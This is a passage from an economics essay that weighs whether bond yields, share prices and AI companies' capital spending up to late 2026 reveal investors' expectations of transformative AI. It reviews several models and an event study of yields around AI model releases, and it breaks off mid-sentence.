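Maresca's earlier model also assumes that workers lose their wages to AI, but it predicts much higher interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, all households start equally rich and can buy productive capital. When transformative AI arrives, growth jumps to 30%, AI replaces all human labour, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment. In the main case, a household 10% richer than average gets 10% more of the AI labour. The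 total is fixed, so any household's gain comes at the expense of others.

The wages at stake can be large compared with a household's savings. Suppose a household has capital of 100, and the wages at stake are worth 700 in today's terms. If it adds 1 to its capital and no other household does, its share of the AI labour rises by 1%, which is worth 7. With a 1% chance that AI arrives this year, the extra unit of capital brings an expected 0.07, or 7% a year on top of its ordinary return. In this model, a bond gives its owner no share of the AI labour, so nobody will lend unless the interest rate makes up the difference.

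Maresca calculated the rates for two timelines. One follows Cotra's forecasts, and the other comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus and assigns a higher probability to transformative AI arriving in the next few years.

| Timeline | How AI labour is shared | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Regardless of wealth | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | In proportion to wealth | 9.85% | 12.22% |
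| Metaculus | Regardless of wealth | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to wealth | 16.34% | 12.47% |

The rows without a race correspond to the model of Chow and colleagues with no risk of extinction. Without a race, people expect to be rich and save so little that they run down the economy's capital for the first 5 to 12 years. With a race, they save about 80% of what the economy produces. Because everyone does this, nobody gets ahead, and they would all be better off if they could agree to stop. Maresca concedes that saving on this scale is extreme and that real people would respond less. Making AI labour depend even more heavily on wealth adds only about three points at most to either rate.

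The extra saving reduces the ordinary return on capital, but bond rates still rise, on the assumption that holding capital helps savers compete for AI labour and holding bonds doesn't. The direction of the result depends on this assumption. If AI labour instead went to whoever was richest, with government bonds counting as wealth, a bond would give the same advantage as capital. Its yield would then have to match the ordinary return on capital, which the extra saving pushes down.

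Maresca says the two papers together "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In the first, all households can buy the asset that will matter after AI arrives, while in the second, workers can buy only safe investments. Fear of losing one's wages could therefore push the safe rate towards zero or above 16%, depending on what people are able to buy.

### A savings glut after the boom

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, reaches low rates by a different route, in which the savers are the rich. The rate formula assumes that people want wealth only for what they can later buy with it. Caballero's capital owners also enjoy having it, so they save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

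*R* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*),

where ρ is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θ*W* is one third, the rate is 3%. If their wealth triples, θ*W* becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%.

AI makes the owners of data centres wealthier because they collect the income from work that people used to do. They save much of that income, which lowers the interest rate, and cheaper finance makes it worthwhile to keep more AI capital in use. An economy can therefore settle with either a little capital or a lot of capital and a lower interest rate. Workers earn higher wages in the high-capital economy, but their share of national income is smaller. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, the rate falls because workers fear losses.

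The economy moves from the first condition to the second only if investors overvalue AI capital for a while. High share prices then lead companies to build more of it, and their demand for funds pushes interest rates up. When returns disappoint, investors expect less and share prices fall. If companies have built enough AI capital by then, it stays in use and the interest rate ends up below where it started. Otherwise, the economy returns to the first condition.

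This implies that bond yields at different maturities could move in opposite directions. Suppose the short-term real rate is 3% today, and investors come to expect 5% during a five-year boom and 2% afterwards. If a long yield is the average of the expected short rates, the ten-year yield rises to 3.5% while the 30-year yield falls to 2.5%. An observer who looked only at the 30-year bond would see the real rate fall, even though investors had become more hopeful about AI. Caballero considers the fall in long-term yields around model releases consistent with this.

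The model has not been fitted to data, and its numerical examples are only illustrative. It also describes an economy that becomes richer and then stops growing, which is much less extreme than 30% growth year after year. In Caballero's equation for the interest rate, each percentage point of consumption growth still adds a percentage point to the rate, so a boom lasting the full term of a 30-year bond would push rates up while the savings glut pushed them down.

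### Safer government debt

The formula applies to a bond that is certain to pay. Repayment of a US Treasury bond depends on future taxes, and investors want compensation for the risk that the government will default or let inflation erode the value of its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes this debt safer, so good news about AI should lower its yield.

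The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the federal budget for Congress, estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government collects $572 billion less, while its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect. Tax revenue rises slightly more than incomes because people move into higher tax brackets. Medicare costs depend on how many people turn 65, and once a person starts drawing Social Security, the payments rise with prices instead of wages. Most of the additional revenue is therefore available to pay bondholders.

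They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of federal debt, about 4% of its market value. If investors took full account of this, the yield on ordinary Treasury bonds would fall by about 70 basis points. With an extra half a percentage point of growth, debt in 2055 would be 124% of GDP instead of the 172% the budget office projects.

Kung and colleagues assume, as is usual, that the real interest rate rises with growth. This roughly halves the gain to bondholders, which would be $2.5 trillion if rates did not change. They claim that the improvement in public finances outweighs the effect of higher rates.

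Only part of the fall would show up in real rates. Kung and colleagues break down a fall of 101 basis points, which does not match the 70 they give earlier. They attribute 44 basis points to a smaller premium for lending over long periods, 17 to the value investors place on Treasuries as safe and convenient assets, and 39 to lower expected inflation, which does not affect the yield on TIPS.

The main risk to the argument, according to the paper, is that Congress could return the extra revenue to taxpayers, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s. The estimates also come from ordinary growth, and a boom that moved income from wages to profits might bring in less tax. Even if the paper is right about small changes, the effect is limited. Better public finances can remove the compensation for risk and inflation that yields contain today, and perhaps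 make Treasuries more valued as a safe asset. That could offset the effect of slightly faster growth, but it could not plausibly cancel the 28-point rise that Chow and colleagues derive from growth of 30%.

### What an extra dollar will buy

All of these accounts keep the assumption that a person who consumes more gets less from an extra dollar. The writer Nicholas Decker questions it in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Economic growth can mean more of the same goods, but it can also mean better or new ones. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and better. Decker argues that if AI mostly improves what money can buy, a dollar may be worth more in the future than it is now, and people who expect this should save more and accept lower interest rates.

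Higher quality alone is not enough for the argument to hold. Suppose everything Clara buys next year costs the same as today but is twice as good, and she still spends $100. Each dollar brings her twice as much, but she needs an extra dollar less because she is better supplied. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and an extra dollar is worth the same as before. If γ is 2, it is worth half as much, and the interest rate rises. The dollar becomes more valuable only if γ is below 1, which is near the bottom of the usual range; at 0.5, its value rises by 41%.

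Even so, better quality could keep real rates flat. If everything Clara owns becomes twice as good but official statistics don't capture the improvement, measured growth is zero, and with γ at 1 the yield on TIPS does not change.

Decker's case is stronger for new goods. If someone expects AI to produce a treatment that costs $200,000 and adds 20 healthy years, having $200,000 saved when it arrives instead of $150,000 could matter more to them than anything they could buy today, so they should save heavily however rich they expect the world to become.

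One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted that this weakens the argument of Chow and colleagues, who have since added a caveat about it. But the commenter thought that new goods had historically only slowed the decline in the value of an extra dollar, never reversed it. If so, most investors who expected an AI boom would still expect a dollar to matter less to them afterwards. On this view, interest rates alone can't reveal investors' beliefs, but low rates are still some evidence that most investors do not expect transformative AI soon. The commenter's reading of history seems fair, though that history includes no example of the goods that would matter most here.

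### Extinction

None of these mechanisms implies that fear of extinction would lead investors to accept lower yields. Precautionary savers want money for a future in which they are poor, but money is useless if everyone is dead. Extinction would also leave nobody to compete for wealth or pay taxes. Maresca's 2025 paper explicitly leaves out the possibility of extinction.

Pessimism about AI could lower yields if investors expect a survivable catastrophe, such as a war or a collapse in employment. Safe bonds would become more attractive as long as the government could still pay its debts.

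Interest rates can stay flat even when people strongly fear both extinction and the loss of their wages, because the first fear pushes rates up and the second pushes them down. In the two-group example with no borrowing, the workers accepted a rate of −10%. If they also see a 10% chance that humanity will die out during the year, their break-even rate rises to zero, and with a 20% chance it rises to 12.5%.

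Precautionary saving can more easily offset a small, distant risk of extinction than a large, near one. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years adds so little to a 30-year yield that a modest increase in saving could offset it. To offset a 50% chance within ten years, workers would have to save enormous sums for a future they thought they had only a 50% chance of seeing.

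## What bond yields, share prices and AI spending have done since 2023

When Chow and colleagues published their essay in January 2023, few people would have disputed its second premise, that long-term real interest rates were not high. The US 30-year real yield has more than doubled since then. The table shows real yields on ten-year and 30-year TIPS. Entries without a day are monthly averages, except the ten-year figures for 2025.

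| Date | Ten-year | 30-year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| July 2025 | 2.06% | 2.61% |
| December 2025 | about 1.85% | 2.58% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.96% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

The 30-year averages come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The ten-year averages come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025), except for May 2026, which comes from the series of the same name in FRED's archive, ALFRED (2026). Single-day figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). For the ten-year yield in 2025, the July entry is a mid-month reading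 from YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), and the December entry is calculated from the yearly rise of 1.06 points that EconoTimes reported.

The 30-year yield was as low as −0.44% in November 2021, and it rose as much from then to January 2023 as it has since. Most of the earlier rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

The 30-year TIPS auction of 20 August 2026 produced a yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001, when the yield was 3.465%. The record is a little less striking because the Treasury then stopped selling 30-year TIPS until February 2010. Enna noted that the day before the 2026 auction, the Treasury had announced it would double its purchases of its own long bonds, which briefly lowered 30-year yields by about 9 basis points. Without that announcement, the auction yield might have passed 3%.

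Real rates are now high by the standards of the past two decades. The ten-year yield of 2.91% is above every monthly average in FRED's series from 2003 to 2024, including the 2.89% of November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. But rates are still low compared with what the theory predicts if transformative AI is near. In Chow and colleagues' model, an even chance of transformative AI by 2032 would add 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, far more than the whole rise since 2021. The second premise therefore still holds against very short timelines. Whether it holds against more moderate ones depends on why yields rose and what they would have been without AI.

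### Why yields rose in 2026

The war in Iran, which began in late February, is an obvious possible cause of the rise in Treasury yields. Ma (2026), in *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, dates the rise from the start of the war, which raised oil prices and led investors to expect higher interest rates from the Federal Reserve. By late September, Brent crude had risen about 73% since the start of the year, and economists expected inflation to reach 3.6%, up from 2.4% in January.

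However, investors' long-run inflation expectations barely changed. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields was 2.27 points at the August 2025 auction of 30-year TIPS, according to *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.650%* (Enna, 2025). A year later the gap was 2.26 points, although the real yield had risen by 0.32 points. The timing of the rise is also hard to explain by the war. In late April, two months into the war, the ten-year real yield was still only about 1.9%, close to its December level.

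The war could still have raised real yields indirectly. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight inflation by raising its interest rate, they expect higher real returns on short-term loans, so they also want a higher real yield on ten-year bonds. The two-year Treasury yield did rise more than the ten-year in the year to early December, by 1.34 percentage points compared with 0.96, and EconoTimes reported that traders considered a rate increase that month almost certain.

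Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, blames the federal deficit for rising bond yields. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) uses national accounts, which show which parts of the economy save more than they invest and which have to borrow. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance became net borrowers, and for a few years they borrowed as much as the whole US borrowed from abroad. In early 2026 these companies were still net savers, and the government was the net borrower. Its deficit for the 2026 fiscal year was $1.99 trillion, 12% more than the year before.

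Comparisons between countries also suggest that government deficits, rather than AI companies' borrowing, explain the rise in yields. According to Capital Economics' *The bond market isn’t panicking*, yields rose most in the US, Britain, France and Italy, where public finances are most precarious. Fortune (2026) cited Brooks's observation that Switzerland and Sweden, which have low deficits, had avoided the general rise. If AI companies were using up the world's savings, Swiss and Swedish yields should have risen too, because savers there can also buy American corporate bonds.

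The Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) reports the results of an October poll of a panel of finance experts. About 80%, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening public finances had contributed substantially to the rise in long-term yields across advanced economies. Many of them added that there were other causes.

The deficit explanation has two weaknesses. Deficits were large well before yields jumped in August, and Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, found no obvious trigger for that month's bond sell-off. Brooks's figures on company saving also stop in March, before most of the year's rise in real yields.

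*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the largest AI companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Vivek Paul of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, said unusual competition for capital was showing up in bond yields. UBS's *Bond markets are repricing more than inflation* says that technology companies prefer to borrow for long periods, so their bonds compete most directly with long-term government bonds.

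Allianz Trade's *Ten top-of-mind questions on the bond market rout* gives a more cautious estimate. Companies' net borrowing through bonds had risen to $356 billion, from $48 billion in the same part of the previous year, largely because of AI, and was equal to about half of the Treasury's net borrowing. But Allianz Trade blamed this borrowing only partly for the rout, because swap spreads had stayed stable. A swap spread is the difference between a Treasury yield and the fixed rate that traders exchange for a stream of short-term rates. Nobody lends the principal in a swap, so a large increase in the supply of bonds should push Treasury yields up relative to swap rates. The stable spreads also weaken Brooks's argument, because the spread should have moved too if investors had become more worried about government debt in particular.

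The last explanation is that investors expect faster growth. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, described how some analysts split the rise in an ordinary yield into a real part and an inflation part, and treat the real part as a sign of growth. In the month to 25 September, the five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points, of which 0.66 were real. This is good evidence that inflation was not the main driver, but weak evidence that investors expect faster growth, because real yields also rise when lenders demand extra return to absorb too large a supply of bonds.

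Share prices support the growth explanation a little better. Stocks were near record highs while yields rose in August and September, and a loss of faith in the government's finances would probably have pushed them down. But the economy was growing at an ordinary rate of about 2% a year, and the analysts Phillips cited said only that this was stronger than expected.

The effects of these causes are hard to separate because data centres add to both borrowing and growth, and strong growth gives the Federal Reserve more reason to raise rates. The evidence best fits the view that large deficits keep real yields high in general, while a hot economy and expected rate increases account for most of the rise since May. Investors could hold all these views without believing in transformative AI.

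### Two scares about AI

How yields react to sudden bad news about AI can also help separate the causes. If hopes for AI pushed yields up, yields should fall when those hopes fade.

On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10%, and the 30-year yield fell by 10, even though two reports that day had shown higher inflation than expected, which would normally raise yields. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, and the research firm Gartner had estimated that operators of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 but would get only $3.6 trillion. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, concluded that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and that hopes for growth had driven much of the earlier rise in yields.

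That is a plausible reading, but yields would also have fallen if investors had expected AI companies to borrow less, or had moved money from risky assets into safe ones. The episode is evidence that news about AI can move Treasury yields by a tenth of a percentage point in a day, but it can't show which of these explanations is right.

A larger sell-off followed the midterm elections in early November. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

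Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, called this the perfect "natural experiment". Yields on two-year and ten-year Treasury bonds fell during the week, but the ten-year forward yield did not. The forward yield is the yield that today's bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting ten years from now. Brooks argued that if AI had been driving up long-term yields, the forward yield should have fallen too, and that the lack of a fall points to worry about government debt.

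He also looked at the jobs report of 6 November. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with the 70,000 forecasters expected, and the two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. He reasoned that if investors thought American growth depended on AI, good news about jobs should have moved yields less than usual in a week when AI was in trouble.

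The experiment is weaker evidence than Brooks suggests. The jobs report is a single observation. A fall in share prices does not cancel the bonds AI companies have already sold, or most of the construction they have already ordered, so a week is too short to show how their borrowing affects yields. Real yields moved little. The seven-year TIPS yield rose from 2.42% on 30 October to 2.51% on 4 November, then slipped to 2.46% on the day of the crash, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

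The pattern Brooks found is also what the theory predicts if investors expect AI to arrive a little later. Suppose they see a 10% chance that transformative AI will make money worthless within ten years, and a 20% chance within 20. New restrictions on data centres then lead them to move one percentage point of probability from the first decade to the second. The ten-year yield falls by about 11 basis points, because money is slightly more likely to be useful in ten years. The forward yield rises by the same amount, because more of the risk now lies in the second decade. A fall in shorter yields without a fall in the forward yield therefore doesn't rule out a role for AI timelines, although it counts against the idea that investors had suddenly given up on AI.

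### How much belief in AI the yields could contain

Without settling the dispute over causes, an observer can ask how much belief in transformative AI today's yields could contain at most. By the long-bond formula derived earlier, a probability *p* of transformative AI within *T* years raises the yield by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* if a dollar is worthless afterwards. Turning this around gives

*p* = 1 − e^(−*T* × gap),

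where the gap is the difference between the actual yield and the baseline, the yield that investors would accept if they saw no chance of transformative AI.

Suppose the 30-year real yield is 3%. If the baseline is 1%, the gap is two points and *p* is about 45%. If the baseline is 2%, *p* is about 26%. Nobody can observe the baseline, and the candidates differ widely:

| Baseline for the 30-year yield | Where it comes from | Highest *p* if the yield is 3% | Highest *p* if the yield is 3.28% |
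|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Roughly the average 30-year yield from 2010 to 2019 | 45% | 50% |
| 1.6% | The 30-year yield at the end of 2022 | 34% | 40% |
| 2.0% | Roughly the average ten-year yield from 2003 to 2007 | 26% | 32% |
| 2.8% | Chow and colleagues' model without AI | 6% | 13% |
| 3.465% | The auction of October 2001 | 0% | 0% |

Bond yields in the 2010s are a doubtful guide to what is normal, because growth was slow after the financial crisis and central banks held yields down by buying bonds, which they no longer do. Yields from the early 2000s don't have that problem, but the American government had much less debt then. Christensen and Rudebusch face a similar difficulty estimating the natural rate of interest.

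These values of *p* are ceilings because they attribute the entire gap between the yield and the baseline to AI. With a baseline of 1% and a yield of 3%, attributing one point of the gap to deficits or expected rate increases instead lowers the ceiling from 45% to 26%, the same as raising the baseline to 2%. Attributing both points to them lowers it to zero. The calculation therefore can't show that investors believe in transformative AI at all.

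The ceilings also rest on two assumptions, and if either is wrong, investors could assign AI a higher probability than the table allows. The first is that a dollar is worth nothing after AI arrives. With growth of 30% a year, a dollar would soon be worth so little that the 45% ceiling would rise by only a few points. If a dollar kept half its value, a gap of two points would be consistent with a probability of about 90%, but a dollar would keep that much value only in a fairly modest boom, in which people became about twice as rich as they would otherwise have been. The second assumption is that AI does nothing to hold yields down. If workers' fear for their wages has lowered the 30-year yield by one point, the gap to explain is three points instead of two, and the ceiling rises to about 59%.

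Ten-year bonds set a tighter limit on the chance that transformative AI arrives early. The ten-year real yield averaged about 0.4% in the 2010s and 2.1% from 2003 to 2007. Under the same assumptions, a yield of 2.91% is consistent with at most a 22% chance of transformative AI within ten years if the 2010s average is the baseline, and at most an 8% chance if the 2003 to 2007 average is.

In January 2023, when the 30-year yield was 1.42%, a baseline of 1% would have given a ceiling of about 12%. Yields are therefore much weaker evidence than they were against belief in transformative AI within 30 years. They are now consistent with that belief but don't show that investors hold it.

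### Why share prices are harder to read

AI can raise both a company's expected profits and the return that investors require, and the two changes can cancel out in its share price. If a company will pay a dividend of *D* next year, the dividend will grow at a rate *g* for ever, and investors require a return *r* for waiting and taking risk, then a share is worth

*D*/(*r* − *g*).

A share that pays a $1 dividend, growing at 3% a year, is worth $20 to investors who require an 8% return. If AI leads them to expect 5% dividend growth and nothing else changes, the price rises to $33. But if the whole economy grows faster, interest rates should rise too, and with a required return of 10% the price is $20 again. The price is also $20 if investors expect 5% growth and still require 8%, but see a 2% risk each year that everyone will die and the dividends will stop. Investors who expect no change,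 a worldwide boom, or a boom that may end in extinction could therefore agree on the share's price.

A single company's share price is even harder to interpret, because the company can win customers from its rivals or take over work that other companies' employees used to do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest public offering on record, and was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

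To justify that valuation, Anthropic needs enormous profits, but not a transformed economy. If investors will eventually pay 20 times a year's profit for Anthropic, as they do for many successful companies, it has to earn about $88 billion a year. Apple earned more than that in its 2025 financial year. An investor could therefore buy the shares at that price believing that Anthropic will become another Apple, partly by taking business from OpenAI, while the world economy otherwise grows by 2% a year.

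Share prices also move too quickly for changing timelines to be the main cause. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of listing (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above that level (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026). The company's value rose from less than about $1.5 trillion to roughly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks. Investors may have changed their minds about Anthropic's revenue, its competitors or the risk of new laws, and some were probably just following the price.

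The November sell-off came from similar concerns, in this case about stricter permits for data centres and expensive borrowing. Stricter permits could reduce AI companies' profits and delay transformative AI by a year or two without making it much less likely in the end. Expensive borrowing would hurt companies that depend on loans, but it might help those that can pay for data centres out of their own income.

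Share prices and bond yields suggested opposite conclusions about investors' belief in AI that autumn. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026), which suggests that investors were losing faith. Meanwhile, the ten-year real yield rose from an average of 2.64% in September to 2.91% in early December, which by the reasoning of Chow and colleagues suggests that investors expected faster growth or greater danger.

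### What AI spending implies

AI companies' spending also reveals something about their expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much growth their managers must expect. The five companies spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 come to $755 billion, and the paper's own estimate for 2027 is $1.09 trillion.

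They assume that managers invest only if they expect at least to earn back the cost of their capital. In their model, if AI equipment becomes *m* times as productive, companies want *m* times as much of it. They assume that it wears out at 25% a year, and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what had worn out. The companies must therefore have started with equipment worth $620 billion. To reach the new level and stay there from 2024 to 2027, they have to replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year, buy the additional equipment, and replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Their total spending, in billions of dollars, is

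620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*] = 620 × (1.75*m* − 0.75).

Spending for the four years totals $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7. This means that spending on this scale only makes sense if the AI part of the economy has become about 2.7 times as productive.

The authors then suppose that another jump of the same size has an even chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose even odds to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities in this table are assumptions and do not come from spending:

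| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Total GDP growth added by AI by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

They call the last case a "singularity". Spread over seven years, it adds a little under 7% a year to economic growth. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues have in mind.

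For the years after 2030, they use share prices and assume that investors require a real return of about 8%, which is roughly the 2.7% then available on 30-year TIPS plus an equity premium of 5%. Companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends worth 1.06% of their market value, so by the share-price formula above, investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump produces about that much growth on average.

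The paper's 7% growth estimate describes the AI sector, and the whole economy would approach that rate only after AI had grown to make up nearly all of output. The estimate also depends on the assumed equity premium, and a premium of 4% would lower it to about 6%. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back their own shares, which a dividend yield leaves out, and counting those payments would lower the estimate further. Because the calculation uses the TIPS yield, it can't independently confirm inferences from bond yields. If share prices and dividends stayed the same, any rise in the TIPS yield would increase the estimate of the growth investors expect, even if deficits had caused the rise.

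The growth would also be very uneven. Even with a 4% chance of a jump each year, the most likely number of jumps in the 20 years after 2030 is zero. If there are no further jumps by 2030, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050, with a tenth percentile of 5% and a ninetieth percentile of 58%.

This unevenness explains why the safe interest rate hardly rises in the model. The rate formula of Chow and colleagues uses one number, γ, for both a person's dislike of uneven spending over time and their dislike of risk. Wachter and Wachter separate the two, keeping the dislike of uneven spending at 1 and varying risk aversion. With mild risk aversion of 1, the safe rate rises from 3.90% without AI to 5.85% when AI dominates the economy. With risk aversion of 3, it rises only from 3.63% to 4.16%, and with 6 it barely moves, because a cautious saver who expects a boom in one year out of 25 still has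 to plan for the years without one. Risk instead raises the equity premium, by about three points when risk aversion is 3.

In the model, share prices also need not move much. An investment that pays out everything the economy consumes costs 49.5 times a year's consumption in every version, with or without AI, because expected growth and the required return rise together. Only companies that gain or lose more than average would see their share prices change relative to their earnings.

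Wachter and Wachter discuss two reasons why managers' spending might overstate what AI will achieve. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company may be building for a market that only one or two of them can win. To test the second possibility, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The spending still implied a large gain in productivity, ranging from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. This makes it less likely that rivalry alone explains the spending, but the managers could still all be making the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter write that the building programme will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the boom never comes.

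Spending is still better evidence than a share price of what the people closest to AI expect, because managers can't quickly sell a half-built data centre. But they are betting on profits within a few years, and wouldn't build less if they thought extinction was possible decades from now. The model also leaves out extinction, so it can't help measure how much investors fear it.

The small rise in the safe rate is the most important result for the debate over interest rates. It means that even if investors expected AI to make growth several times faster than normal, the 30-year yield might rise by less than it did in 2026 alone. The yield on actual Treasury bonds might rise even less because, as Wachter and Wachter point out, like Kung and colleagues, faster growth makes government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth a year for 30 years would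 reduce American debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65%, and that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise. The half-point rise in their model would then appear in Treasury yields as a rise of about 0.1 to 0.3 points.

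## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The level of a bond yield is hard to interpret because it reflects deficits, central bank policy, ageing and beliefs about AI. Most of these hardly change over a few weeks. If deficits add a percentage point to the 30-year yield, they add it both before and after an AI company releases a new model, so subtracting one yield from the other removes their effect.

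In an event study, a researcher lists the dates on which a given kind of news arrived, measures how far a price moved around each date, and averages the results. Other news will have arrived around the same dates, but if its timing has nothing to do with AI, it will push yields up in some cases and down in others, and most of its effect should cancel out over enough dates.

The method can detect only changes in investors' beliefs. If a new model is as good as investors expected, yields should not change, whether investors expect transformative AI in five years or never. If the model is better than they expected, Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that long-term real yields will rise, because explosive growth or extinction now looks closer. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that yields fell when new models were released.

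### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their paper covers the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. These four companies most consistently held the top places on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day, so the 31 releases fall on 30 dates.

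Andrews and Farboodi followed the yields on ordinary Treasuries and TIPS for 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) before and after each release. They started before the release because some outsiders see a model early. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, about as much as in the AI scare of 15 October 2026, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

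Windows this long overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800. In 2025, which had 16 release dates, a typical day fell within about four windows. The authors therefore estimated a typical effect for each day of the window and assumed that overlapping effects add up. For example, 12 August 2025 was five trading days after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and three after the release of GPT-5. They treat that day's change in yields as the sum of a typical fifth-day effect, a typical third-day effect, the effects of other nearby releases and the effects of whatever else happened that day.

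This correction separates the effects of the releases only if they all affect yields in the same way. Otherwise, the estimate for the third day will include effects from other days. The authors admit this, but think an imperfect correction is better than ignoring the overlap.

### Could the fall be a coincidence?

Bond yields often move by 10 basis points in three weeks for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to judge whether the falls around releases were unusual.

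In the permutation test, a computer picks random trading days, as many in each year as there were real release dates, and repeats the calculation as if AI companies had released models on those days. It does this 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of these runs in which chance alone produces a change at least as extreme as the real one. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

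Random dates are a poor comparison if companies respond to each other, for instance by rushing out a model after a rival's launch. The time-shift test keeps the real sequence of releases and shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, so each release is matched with yields from another time. If yields fall more under the true alignment than under nearly all the false ones, coincidence becomes less plausible. The test requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it excludes releases after early July 2025, which reduces the 30 dates to 22.

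They also corrected for testing many bonds. With 12 independent tests, there is a 46% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Yields on different bonds move together, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

With windows of 15 days on either side, the corrected p-value for all 30 dates is 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. With 30 days on either side, the values are 0.132 and 0.150, and neither is significant. The evidence that yields stay down for six weeks is therefore weaker than the evidence that they fall at all. Even the best of these results is borderline, because doubling its p-value to allow for the choice between two windows gives 0.078.

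A single unrelated event could also dominate so small a sample. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4, and frightened investors bought safe bonds. The authors redid their calculations leaving out each date in turn, then every possible pair and trio. Leaving out any one date changed little. Without certain pairs or trios, yields still fell, but the result was no longer statistically significant.

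### Good and bad news about AI progress

Some releases impress people and others disappoint them, so an average over all 30 could hide two different reactions. To separate these, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when a single AI system will first pass a set of demanding tests, including a hard version of the Turing test, robotics and knowledge exams. Between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after it, the median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

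Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that shortened the forecast. Around the other 13, they changed little. The corrected p-values are:

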